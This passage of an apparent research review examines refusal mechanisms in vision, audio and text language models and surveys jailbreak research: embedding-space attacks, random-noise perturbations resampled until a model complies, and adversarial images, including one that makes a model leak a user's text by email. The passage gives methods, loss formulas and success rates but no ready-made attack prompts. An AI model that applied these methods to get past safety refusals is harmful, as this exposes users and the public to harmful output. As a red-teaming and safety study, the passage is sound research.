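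Disabling the text neurons also reduced refusals of harmful pictures. With the neutral instruction, refusals fell by 20 percentage points on average, and in Qwen3.5-9B they fell from 93.4% to 60.7%. Disabling the visual neurons had no consistent effect, and in Qwen3-VL-2B it raised refusals by 24 points. Models therefore seem to refuse harmful pictures partly through the same neurons they use to refuse harmful text, which supports the view that multimodal models inherit much of their refusal behaviour from text training.

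Some of these neurons may control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. After Qwen3.5-9B lost its text neurons, its use of stock phrases such as "I cannot" fell about eleven times as much as the refusals GPT-4o identified. In other models, the two fell by similar amounts.

A model can refuse harmful images even when the search finds no visual neurons in it. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful images in the search, so there were few refusals to trace to neurons. By a keyword count, Gemma 4 31B refused over 90% of them, but no single neuron passed the test. Its refusals of images probably depend on many small contributions.

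Li and colleagues also compared text and images by finding the directions at one layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, then removing different numbers of them at once.

The table shows how much this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, in percentage points, and the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions |
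|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 33 | 11 |
| 50 | 6 | 3 | 53 | 25 |
| 100 | 7 | 3 | 43 | 16 |

The researchers conclude that about 5 directions capture text safety, while visual safety needs at least 50. Their measurements support this only weakly. Removing the 5 text directions lowered the model's refusal rate by just 5 points, so these directions can't contain most of what makes it refuse text. For images, removing 50 directions had a larger effect than removing 1, but much of the increase also occurred with random directions. After subtracting the random effect, one direction accounts for 25 points and fifty for 28. The effect for images also grew between 5 and 50 directions in three other models, by 35 points in Qwen3-VL-2B, but the researchers had no comparison with random directions for those models. The neuron counts are better evidence that models organise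 the two kinds of refusal differently.

### Re-centring the refusal direction

Models may also represent harm in images along the same direction they use for harm in text. D'Incà and colleagues extracted refusal directions from text prompts alone and used them to make five models refuse harmful pictures. The obstacle was an offset they had found in Gemma 3, which shifted all pictures, harmful or not, towards refusal.

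Suppose a harmless picture has a projection of 5 on the refusal direction and a harmful one has 7. Both are positive, so a method that amplifies positive projections would make the model refuse both. If randomly coloured images average 6, subtracting this average leaves −1 for the harmless picture and 1 for the harmful one. The difference between them hasn't changed, but the method would now make the model refuse only the harmful one.

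The full method, called MARS, works on the hidden state h at one layer while the model generates its first token. With m as the average state for coloured images and r̂ as the text refusal direction, it computes

p = r̂ · (h − m)

and changes the state only if p is positive:

h′ = h + ρ r̂

Here ρ is the distance from the re-centred state to the average state for accepted text or for refused text, whichever is nearer. This keeps the step within a range the model already occupies when it reads text. D'Incà and colleagues chose the layer using text and the coloured images, so they needed no harmful images at any stage.

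They tested the method by asking for captions of 5,000 pairs of harmful and harmless pictures. Refusal rates in percent were as follows:

| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 | 43.3 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 | 68.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 | 70.4 | 0.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 | 78.5 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
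| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 | 51.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Without re-centring, the same method made Molmo2 refuse 99.2% of the harmless pictures. With re-centring, the text direction distinguished harmful from harmless pictures fairly well, even in a model that had described almost all of them. The last position therefore contained usable evidence of harm that the model didn't turn into a refusal. This is hard to explain if the relevant layers never processed the pictures for harm. The method also worked on some videos. On a benchmark of harmful clips with innocuous prompts, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusals from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL3.5's only from 4.7% to 11.9%.

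The offset itself probably doesn't cause weak refusal, at least in Gemma 3. If all pictures lean towards refusal, the model should refuse too many of them, yet it described more than 80% of the harmful ones. More likely, the harm signal from pictures is too weak, or training never taught the model to act on it. MARS adds a strong push as well as correcting the offset, so its success doesn't show that the correction alone would be enough. The push also lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a test of college-level questions about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, although the other four models kept their scores.

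A picture can also suggest something harmful without showing it. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary evidence that replacing a harmful object in an image with a harmless one weakens the refusal signal in the model's late layers, even though the model infers the original object from its surroundings.

A model can also see a harmless image and still refuse to answer a question about it. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to abstain whenever an answer was uncertain. The models then declined many questions they had answered before. The images still influenced their computations, but the late layers shifted towards refusal. The hidden states for answers and abstentions were clearly distinct in Qwen3-VL but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision, so a correction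 that suits one model may not suit another.

### Spoken requests

Speech allows a closer comparison than photographs do, because a recording can contain the same words as a typed request. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models thousands of harmful requests in English and Chinese as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. Most of the speech was synthetic. To make sure the words were intelligible, the researchers discarded any clip in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong.

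Models generally still refused harmful requests when they were spoken. Without jailbreaks, every open model tested and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of the requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 82.5% of the English requests as text and 92.1% as clear speech. Jailbreaks that build up over several turns reduced refusals of text to below 15% in most models, while refusals of speech fell somewhat less. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the models giving longer, more detailed answers to text.

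*Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, which also found that spoken prompts did not consistently lead to more toxic responses than typed ones. Phi4 gave more toxic responses to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to typed ones, but the differences were modest.

Private information was an exception in some models. When users asked Gemini-3-Pro to repeat, format or save credentials such as passwords and account numbers, it disclosed them in 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of clearly spoken ones. The open models disclosed slightly less in speech than in text. Gemini-3-Flash identified the information as sensitive in 98.0% of the clear English recordings, yet disclosed it in 88.8% of them. The failure evidently came after the model had processed the speech and detected the risk.

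In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) examined how five models refuse spoken requests. They used 588 pairs of recordings, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject. They computed a refusal direction at the adapter and at several layers of the language model. They then removed it at one place at a time and measured the change in the refusal margin, the refusal evidence score for the first token of the answer.

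Qwen2.5-Omni's language model has 28 layers, and its margin for harmful recordings started at 6.85. Removing the direction lowered the margin by 7.10 at layer 16 and by 9.19 at layer 17, but by only 0.10 at layer 8 and 0.013 at the adapter. Blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7, so the model was using the audio. In all five models, removing the direction had the largest effect in the middle or later layers of the language model.

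The direction was largely the same for speech and text. When Foo and Lee removed the direction computed from typed requests while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech, the effect was 99% as large as when they removed the speech direction. In the reverse test, removing the speech direction while the model processed text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The model may convert speech into something close to a transcript before it reaches these layers, which would explain why refusal works about as well for spoken words as for typed ones.

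This doesn't show that the early layers are unnecessary for speech. At layer 8, the states already separated harmful from harmless recordings almost perfectly, so later layers may have restored the direction after its removal. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the harmless requests followed templates while the harmful ones were more natural. When Foo and Lee switched to natural harmless requests, the effect at layer 16 shrank from 7.10 to 1.79. A change in the margin also doesn't always change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5's.

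Models do much worse when the sound of a request, rather than its wording, reveals the risk. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a speaker asks how to use a power drill, and only the voice shows that the speaker is a child. GPT-4o-Audio answered every such request without mentioning the child, and Gemini-3-Pro took the child's voice into account in 39.5% of cases. Given a transcript with an added sentence saying that the speaker was a child, the safest of three text models responded appropriately 92.5% of the time.

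This resembles the difference between images of text and photographs. Refusal training transfers well to new kinds of input when the harm is expressed in words, and poorly when it isn't. The reason may be missing training, since the training examples express harm in sentences. It could also be a mismatch between the model's internal states for typed text and those for wordless images and sounds, since a model may turn speech and images of text into states much like those of typed text.

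Poor perception explains only some of the failures. In another test, a user asked about something private while other people could be heard. GPT-4o-Audio detected the other voices 57.5% of the time when asked directly, but warned the user or held back in only 8.3% of cases. Gemini-3-Pro detected them 91.5% of the time and responded appropriately in 94.3% of cases, so at least one model can act reliably on a risk present only in the sound.

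## What embedding-space attacks show

Models fail to refuse many ordinary harmful photographs, and embedding-space attacks show how much worse this weakness can become when an attacker has a large space of inputs to search. In these attacks, someone with access to a model's input vectors adjusts them directly until the model complies. The vectors don't have to match any real token. Most of the experiments use text models, which have no encoder or adapter that could distort the harmful content before it reaches the model.

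### Searching over vectors and over tokens

Suppose a model refuses a request with the token embeddings e. The attacker leaves the weights alone, places some free vectors v after the request and picks a target y, usually the opening words of a compliant answer. The attack then looks for the v that minimises

L(v) = −Σ log p(yₜ | e, v, y₍<ₜ₎)

Developers who train an adapter on captions minimise nearly the same loss as the attacker, but they change the adapter's weights instead of the input.

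The gradient g has one entry for each number in v, the rate at which the loss changes as that number increases. For a small step d,

L(v + d) ≈ L(v) + g · d

so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. One backward pass through the network gives the whole gradient, which lets the attacker improve thousands of numbers at once and then repeat the calculation from the new position.

Token attacks can't change the input in small steps. Replacing "lock" with "key" moves the vector from one row of the embedding table to another, and the gradient's linear approximation can be badly wrong over that distance. GCG, the standard method for optimising a suffix of tokens, therefore uses the gradient only to find promising replacements, then runs the model to check them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) reports that optimising vectors took only nine steps on average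 to get an affirmative response and was four orders of magnitude faster than comparable token attacks.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect token searches to be hard. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best token prompt of limited length is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. But this is a worst-case result, and an attacker can succeed with a prompt that isn't the best.

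### Counting successes

Schwinn and colleagues attacked four open 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard). They froze the weights and put no limit on how far the vectors could move. When they optimised vectors separately for each request, the attack succeeded at some point for every request in every model. The only exception was Vicuna with a single added vector, where the success rate was 99.4%.

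This cumulative measure counts the attack on a request as successful if any answer during the optimisation passes the test. The researchers also reported a first-success rate, which scores only the answer the model gave when the target opening first appeared. On Llama 2 this rate was 68.5%. A model can begin with the target words and still refuse in the next sentence. The cumulative measure is realistic for attackers who run the model themselves, since they can read every answer and keep the best. But it gives the attack many chances, and even an unmodified request sometimes succeeds if repeated often enough.

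The test for success was also weak. It counted any answer without phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist" as a success, so nonsense passes and a harmful answer that includes an apology fails. A separate toxicity classifier found significantly more toxic answers under attack in three of the four models, but not in Vicuna.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how much both choices matter. Attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a keyword test, but 2.7% according to a stricter judge model. When the researchers sent each request unchanged and sampled 100 answers, the keyword test counted every request as a successful jailbreak, and the judge model counted half of them.

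*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) retested Schwinn and colleagues' method on 520 requests. It scored one final answer per request and counted it as harmful only if both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it harmful. It compared the method with a version of GCG, which adds tokens, and with its own new attack, which changes the embeddings of the request itself and adds nothing. The table shows success rates in percent.

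| Model | Added tokens, judges | Added vectors, keywords | Added vectors, judges | Altered request, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 29.0 | 69.8 | 46.2 | 78.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.5 | 40.6 | 49.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.5 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 72.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.5 | 82.7 | 18.1 | 75.6 |

On Llama 3.2, the success rate for the added vectors was more than four times as high under the keyword test as under the judges. Some of the answers that passed the test contained only a compliant opening and a list of empty headings. The test can also undercount successes. For the altered requests on Qwen3, it gave a rate of 38.7%, compared with the judges' 72.7%, because a harmful answer that mentions the law or safety may contain a listed phrase and be counted as a failure.

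The two attacks that add something to the request give the closest comparison of tokens with vectors. The success rate was 10 to 17 percentage points higher with vectors in three models and 5 points lower in Llama 3.2. Even where vectors did better, they fell far short of the near-certain success of 2024. The attack that alters the request did much better, partly because it makes up to four attempts per request with different targets. Its success rate on a second benchmark, HarmBench, was 37.5–50.0%.

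In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to the embeddings of six mostly newer models. They tested 100 requests and counted how many got at least one unsafe answer in 20 tries. A judge model scored the answers, and the researchers checked the unsafe ones by hand. With the attack, the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across models, with an average of 81%. Without it, the same number of tries gave rates from 8% to 99%. The attack's effect varied widely by model. It raised the rate from 8% to 58% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 13% to 95% on Qwen2.5 1.5B, but lowered it from 99% to 70% on Mistral 7B.

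Newer models therefore remain vulnerable, though the success rate depends heavily on the attack, the judge and the number of tries. All the models tested had at most 9 billion parameters, so these tests provide little evidence about the largest open models.

### How much room a vector offers

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives an attacker log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, of choice per token, so five tokens give about 85 bits. A single vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 nominal bits, about 770 times as many as the five tokens. Most of these bits probably have no effect on the output, since changing the last digit of one number will rarely alter it.

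To find out how much a model can use, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, optimised one input vector until a frozen model reproduced a chosen text from it. If the vector has d numbers of b bits and the vocabulary has V entries, the longest text it could specify is

N ≤ d × b / log₂ V

tokens, or about 3,860 for Llama 3.1 8B. In practice the model reproduced passages from books of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% accuracy. Some of this comes from the model's ability to guess the next word, so the researchers also used random words, and the limit fell to 792 tokens.

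The vector's own contribution is the drop in the model's uncertainty about the text, which averaged 4,866 bits for the book passages. This is only 7% of the nominal capacity, but 57 times what five tokens carry. The figure was similar for random words, at 4,541 bits. Capacity depends on the model's training as well as the size of the vector. Pythia 1.4B reproduced 160 tokens of a book and Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 512, although both take vectors of the same size.

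At 17 bits per token, 4,866 bits correspond to about 290 freely chosen tokens. Someone who can type a few hundred tokens therefore has as many possibilities as someone who controls one vector, so the advantage of vectors probably comes mainly from gradients. Useful vectors also seem to be plentiful. Kuratov and colleagues started from different random vectors and found solutions for the same text that were far apart, with cosine similarities almost never above 0.8.

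More freedom doesn't always help the attacker. When Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors to work for many requests, success on Vicuna fell from 87.1% to 71.2% as they added more vectors. They suspect overfitting, in which the vectors produce the target opening without a useful answer after it. But severe restrictions weaken attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which compares several defences, reports that unrestricted attacks "essentially always succeed" against all of them. To tell the defences apart, it lets the attacker change only some of the numbers in each vector. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, an attacker who controls 3.125% of a vector can change 112 of its 3,584 numbers. This is direct evidence that room to search contributes to the attacks' success, because only the attacker's freedom changes, while the model and the path through it stay the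 same.

### What added vectors can make a model do

An attacker who must already have a text gains nothing from a vector that makes a model recite it. A useful attack has to draw on knowledge in the model's weights. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied how far vectors placed before a text can do this.

Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which choosing one input vector is enough to produce any of the Vᴺ possible completions of N tokens, where V is the vocabulary size. Choosing one token can produce at most V completions. In LLaMA-7B, they got 24,426 different completions by trying each of its 32,000 tokens, and at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences by varying one vector. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) proves that suitable vectors can make even an untrained,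 one-layer attention network approximate a broad class of functions. These proofs establish that such vectors exist for suitable networks, but not that an optimiser would find them in a trained chat model.

Petrov and colleagues also identified a limit. Suppose an attention head at position i gives the share α of its attention to one added vector. Its attention to each position j of the original text becomes

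A′(i,j) = (1 − α) A(i,j)

and its output becomes

o′ = α b + (1 − α) o

where o is the old output and b depends only on the added vector. The vector can weaken the head's response to the text and push the output in a fixed direction. Within that layer, it can't change which words the head attends to most. If a head gave "bomb" three times as much attention as "build", it still does.

This is enough to prevent a refusal. In the invented model described earlier, two heads attended to the typed word "bomb" and together supplied 0.80 of evidence for harm, above the refusal threshold of 0.6. Vectors that took half of each head's attention would reduce the evidence to 0.40, and the model would comply, even though every layer had processed the word and both heads had attended to it. The adversarial suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied had a similar effect on attention.

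The limit is narrower than it may appear. Changing one layer's output can alter attention in the next, and *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in experiments, more so when they were long. Schwinn and colleagues place their vectors after the request, so the deeper states at those positions depend on the request, and Petrov and colleagues note that their own results may not hold in that case. The limit doesn't cover Li and colleagues' attack, because that attack changes the request's own embeddings.

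In experiments with small models, Petrov and colleagues trained one model to sort numbers in ascending order. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but an optimised prefix never succeeded. When they trained a model on four tasks at once, a prefix could make it perform any one of them with at least 90% accuracy. They conclude that prefixes bring out skills a model already has, and that successful attacks on chat models therefore indicate that safety training hides harmful skills instead of removing them.

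Schwinn and colleagues found a similar result for facts. A version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books correctly answered 3.6% of questions about them, compared with 34.5% for the original. With optimised vectors, it gave the right answer at least once for 30.9% of the questions. However, sampling 100 answers per question produced the right answer for 27.8%, so most of that knowledge was available without an attack on the embeddings.

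### From vectors back to tokens

If optimised vectors could be turned into text, anyone could type the attack. The obvious method, replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, usually destroys the effect.

Suppose the embedding of "lock" is (1, 0) and that of "key" is (0, 1), and an attacker has moved "lock" to (0.9, 0.3). The nearest token is still "lock", with a cosine similarity of 0.95, compared with 0.32 for "key". Replacing the vector with (1, 0) removes the second component, which made the attack work. Li and colleagues saw the same effect in all four models, where replacing their optimised vectors with the nearest tokens gave back the original request word for word.

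A vector that has moved further may be nearest to a different token, but still lose its effect when replaced by that token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised a single vector to keep reasoning models from finishing. With it, four models generated text up to the 4,000-token limit every time, but the nearest token had no such effect. The researchers explain that this token was further away than the vector could be moved and still work.

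They tried to increase this tolerance by adding random noise during the optimisation. The vector could then withstand noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of the model's token embeddings, but it still failed when converted to the nearest token, possibly because random noise rarely points in the direction that matters, whereas conversion can remove the vector's component in that direction. Converting the vector repeatedly during the optimisation didn't help, and neither did using other measures of distance.

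Zhang and colleagues wrote the optimised vector into the model's embedding table as the entry for a rare token, and typing that token triggered the attack. This method requires changing the model before someone else uses it, so it is a backdoor rather than a translation of the attack into ordinary text.

### Skipped layers or a larger search

The vectors in these attacks enter at the input and pass through every layer, as token embeddings do. Added vectors and added tokens therefore take the same path through the network, but they differ in what the attacker can search. The advantage of vectors supports the explanation that they give the attacker more room to search. Their success by itself is not evidence that they skip a safety computation.

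The weaker form of skipped processing, in which the early layers hardly change the vectors, could still apply if the optimiser produced very long vectors or ones that resembled middle-layer states. This looks unlikely for some attacks. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* reports that successful vectors kept almost the same length and direction as the embeddings they started from, and Li and colleagues' vectors also stayed closest to their original tokens. Such vectors are unlike the very long visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5, and the early layers should process them much as they process words.

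Other optimised vectors may lie further from real token embeddings. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) cites earlier work which found that they fall outside the usual distribution of those embeddings. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), by contrast, the tokens nearest to vectors trained for ordinary tasks formed groups of related words. The distance can also depend on the architecture. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model in which every token has an input embedding and 14 further vectors. The model rescales the input embedding but adds the other vectors without rescaling them. An attack on the model's trained-in steering worked almost entirely through the 14 vectors. More than a third of their values ended up outside the range found in real tokens, while the input embeddings stayed nearly within it.

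All these comparisons use the vocabulary. No study seems to have compared optimised vectors with stored hidden states from each layer, as LatentLens does for visual tokens. That would show whether an optimiser tends to find vectors that resemble middle-layer representations of text. The closest evidence is about the effects of such vectors. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) found that vectors trained for ordinary tasks barely changed a model's intermediate representations of sentences and mainly affected the later layers. An attack that worked this way could leave the model able to recognise a harmful request but interfere with its ability to write a refusal, though the study didn't measure refusals.

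These attacks also support explanations other than room to search. Dubey and colleagues added random noise to the embeddings of a request, without computing gradients, and drew new noise whenever the model refused. This eventually got all six models to comply with all 100 requests. Llama 3.1 8B needed 1.8 tries on average and never more than 16, although 20 tries without noise had worked for only 8 requests. Some of the requests that worked only with noise were fairly mild, such as those for personalised medical or investment advice. Still, so few random tries hardly amount to a search. The model could evidently understand the noisy request but no longer refused it reliably, which fits mismatched representation or missing training better than room to search.

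However, being outside the vocabulary can't be enough to prevent refusal, because many vision-language models refuse harmful requests drawn in an image, which they receive as visual tokens outside the text vocabulary. This may be because these models were trained on vast numbers of visual tokens, whereas an ordinary text model was never trained on noisy embeddings.

### Who can supply the vectors

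Anyone who downloads a model's weights can give it any input vectors. They can also remove the refusal direction or fine-tune the model, so embedding-space attacks add little to what they can already do, though these attacks may take fewer resources. Schwinn and colleagues optimised one set of vectors on 130 requests, and the attack succeeded on 93.6% of the remaining ones. Fine-tuning Llama 2 to remove its safety training had a success rate of 88.8% and needed more memory.

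The risk is greater when someone can supply vectors but can't change the model. If a company's serving software accepts embeddings as well as text, its users have this access. They could try random noise, which requires no gradients. In a latent multi-agent system, whoever controls one model can send vectors to the next. Most commercial services don't accept embeddings from users, but many accept images, and changing an image's pixels changes the vectors that the adapter produces.

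## What optimised images show, and why they seldom transfer

An adversarial image is a picture whose pixels an attacker has optimised to make a model behave in a chosen way. The attacker normally needs the model's weights to do this, and most companies keep those secret. Attackers therefore usually optimise the image on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one. If it does, researchers say the image transfers, but images meant to override refusals have proved surprisingly difficult to transfer.

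### From the answer back to the pixels

The attacker minimises much the same loss as in an embedding-space attack but can change only the pixels x. With f for the encoder, proj for the adapter and y for the target answer, the loss is

L(x) = −Σ log p(yₜ | proj(f(x)), request, y₍<ₜ₎)

The backward pass first runs through the language model and gives g, the gradient at the visual tokens. An embedding-space attacker could stop there. For an image, the pass continues through the adapter and the encoder:

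gradient at the pixels = Jᵀ g

The matrix J holds the rate at which each number in the visual tokens changes with each pixel value.

J also limits what an image can achieve. Suppose an adapter turns a picture with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, into one visual token, p = (x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂), and g is (1, 1, −1). Someone who controls p directly can lower the loss by moving p against g. But raising x₁ slightly raises the first and third numbers of p by the same amount, and these effects on the loss cancel. The same happens with x₂, so the gradient at the pixels is zero. Every picture gives a token whose third number is the sum of the other two, and moving p against g would break this rule.

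Real encoders and adapters impose far more complicated restrictions of this kind. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 turns 338,688 pixel values into 576 visual tokens containing about 2.4 million numbers in total, so most combinations of visual tokens don't correspond to any picture. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024) ran into this limit in informal experiments reported in *Image Hijacks*, where they couldn't bring an image's vectors close enough to those of a typed prompt to affect the model's behaviour. They had more success when they optimised the image to make the model give the answers that the prompt would have caused. An attacker therefore needs only a picture whose vectors have the same effect as the prompt's, even if the vectors themselves differ.

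Many studies also set a pixel budget ε, the most that any colour value may change:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 allows each value to change by up to 16 steps, or about 6% of the range. The altered picture still looks much like the original, which matters if the attacker wants someone else to upload it. Users who attack a model themselves don't need to limit the change. Even a budget of 16/255 leaves plenty of room to search. Each colour value in a picture of 224×224 pixels has up to 33 settings, so the number of possible pictures can have more than 228,000 digits.

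### The first attacks

In 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* tested attacks on LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA Adapter, three early open models that add image inputs to a text model. The attacks optimised random images until the model produced a chosen toxic phrase, and they succeeded every time. The paper describes LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the average pixel changes it reports differ by a factor of only about three to five.

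Text attacks did much worse. With up to 30 adversarial tokens, the better of two methods succeeded in at most 8% of cases against Vicuna, a text model trained to avoid toxic answers. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the search was weak, the researchers tested both methods on GPT-2, using cases for which brute force had already found a working input. The search was weak, as even the better method solved only 11.1% of these cases, or 30.6% with ten times as many tokens.

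Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, tested whether a single image could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general. They optimised the image to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, then showed it to the model alongside 40 typed harmful requests. They sampled ten answers per request and checked by hand whether the model had complied. The table shows the percentage of answers in which the 13-billion-parameter MiniGPT-4 complied.

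| Added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2 | 48.9 | 50.1 | 20.0 |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 61.5 | 58.9 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial image, 32/255 | 70.0 | 74.4 | 87.3 | 73.3 |
| Adversarial image, 64/255 | 77.7 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 53.3 |
| Adversarial image, no budget | 78.5 | 91.1 | 84.0 | 63.3 |
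| Adversarial text, 32 tokens | 58.5 | 68.9 | 24.0 | 26.7 |

The 66 sentences used to optimise the image attacked particular groups and humanity as a whole, but the image also made the model more likely to help with disinformation and crime. MiniGPT-4 was easy to attack, since it complied with half of the violent requests even when they came with an ordinary picture. The text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, and in all four categories it was less effective than the image optimised with no limit on pixel changes. The text attack also made the model less likely to help with violence. Qi and colleagues warn that a better search over tokens could narrow the gap between text and image attacks.

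Bailey and colleagues made the comparison with GCG, a stronger token search. Their target was LLaVA with Llama 2 13B Chat, a language model with more thorough refusal training than Vicuna. They tried to make it output a chosen sentence exactly, leak the user's text through a command that would email it to the attacker, or comply with harmful requests. Success rates in percent were as follows:

| Input | Exact sentence | Leaked text | Harmful requests |
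|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Adversarial image, 2/255 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Adversarial image, 4/255 | 94 | 80 | 76 |
| Adversarial image, 16/255 | 99 | 90 | 92 |
| Adversarial image, no budget | 100 | 100 | 64 |
| Adversarial text (GCG) | 13.5 | 0 | 82 |

Optimised images did far better than token searches when the attacker needed exact output, but only modestly better against refusals. Many different answers count as compliance, so the attacker needs less precise control. Continuous inputs make refusals easier to override, but a good token search can come close. Images optimised without a limit on pixel changes did worse on harmful requests, which Bailey and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the target opening.

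An image can also change a model's answers without giving the attacker control over them. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) added adversarial patterns to ordinary photographs and compared 6,615 pairs of answers from four open models. The answers changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, but fewer than 1% contained anything related to the phrase the attack was meant to insert, and only two contained the phrase itself. Their method passes the attack through a second network that partly erases the phrase, so these low rates don't contradict Bailey and colleagues' results.

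### Transfer between open models

The early evidence on transfer was mixed. Qi and colleagues measured how often models gave toxic continuations of a text. An image optimised on MiniGPT-4 raised this rate from 34.2% to 57.5% in InstructBLIP, which uses the same language model as MiniGPT-4, but only from 9.2% to 17.9% in LLaVA with Llama 2. An image optimised on LLaVA raised that model's rate to 52.3%. The rates with optimised images are the highest across several budgets for each pair of models. Toxic continuations are also a weaker test than compliance with harmful requests.

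Bailey and colleagues found that their exact-sentence attack did not transfer between LLaVA and another model, BLIP-2. They then optimised one image on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% of the time on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image had a slight effect, but one too weak to change the output.

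Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, ran a much larger test with more than 40 open models. Most came from Prismatic, a collection of models that combine various encoders, language models and training sets. The researchers optimised each image to make answers that were both harmful and useful more probable across many different requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored the models' answers to new requests.

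The images always worked on the models they were optimised for. Refusal training offered no visible protection, because optimisation took about as long with it as without it. But the images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or the same language model. Optimising one image on eight models at once took about as many steps as optimising it on one. That image worked on all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

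Schaeffer and colleagues then tested transfer between nearly identical models. The four models started from the same weights and differed only in how much additional training data their developers used. An image optimised on the first raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to 40–60%, while the first model's score reached 87.5%. Further training of a single model also weakened the attack. An image optimised after one pass through the training data gave a score of about 40% after three passes, not far above the 30% without an attack.

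Images optimised on a model trained in one stage had no effect on a model trained in two stages, although both models began with identical weights. In one-stage training, the adapter and the language model learn together from the start, whereas two-stage training begins with the adapter learning alone. Since this first stage changes only the adapter, Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the way visual features enter the language model is critical for transfer. In support of this, images optimised on eight very similar models transferred almost perfectly to a ninth, except when the ninth was the two-stage model.

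They also suggest that images give an optimiser too much freedom. There are roughly 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible 512×512 images, compared with about 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, so an optimiser can easily find an image that exploits a quirk of the attacked model. This would explain why attacking eight models was no harder than attacking one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers, which also accept an enormous number of possible images.

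*FORCE* (2025) describes the problem in terms of how sharply the loss rises around a minimum. At a small distance s from the minimum, the loss is higher by about ½cs², where c is the curvature. If the minimum for a second model lies 0.2 away from the minimum for the first, the loss rises by only 0.02 with a curvature of 1, but by 2 with a curvature of 100, which is probably enough to make the attack fail. *FORCE* finds that image jailbreaks lie in sharp regions because they depend heavily on features specific to one model, including some in its early layers, and on image frequencies that carry little meaning.

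### Shared data and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) may explain why the adapter matters so much. It proposes that attacks on data can transfer between models, but attacks on internal representations usually can't, because each model has its own internal coordinates.

Their mathematical example uses two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w is the vector that turns it into an output. The second has the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the output vector Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel:

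(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

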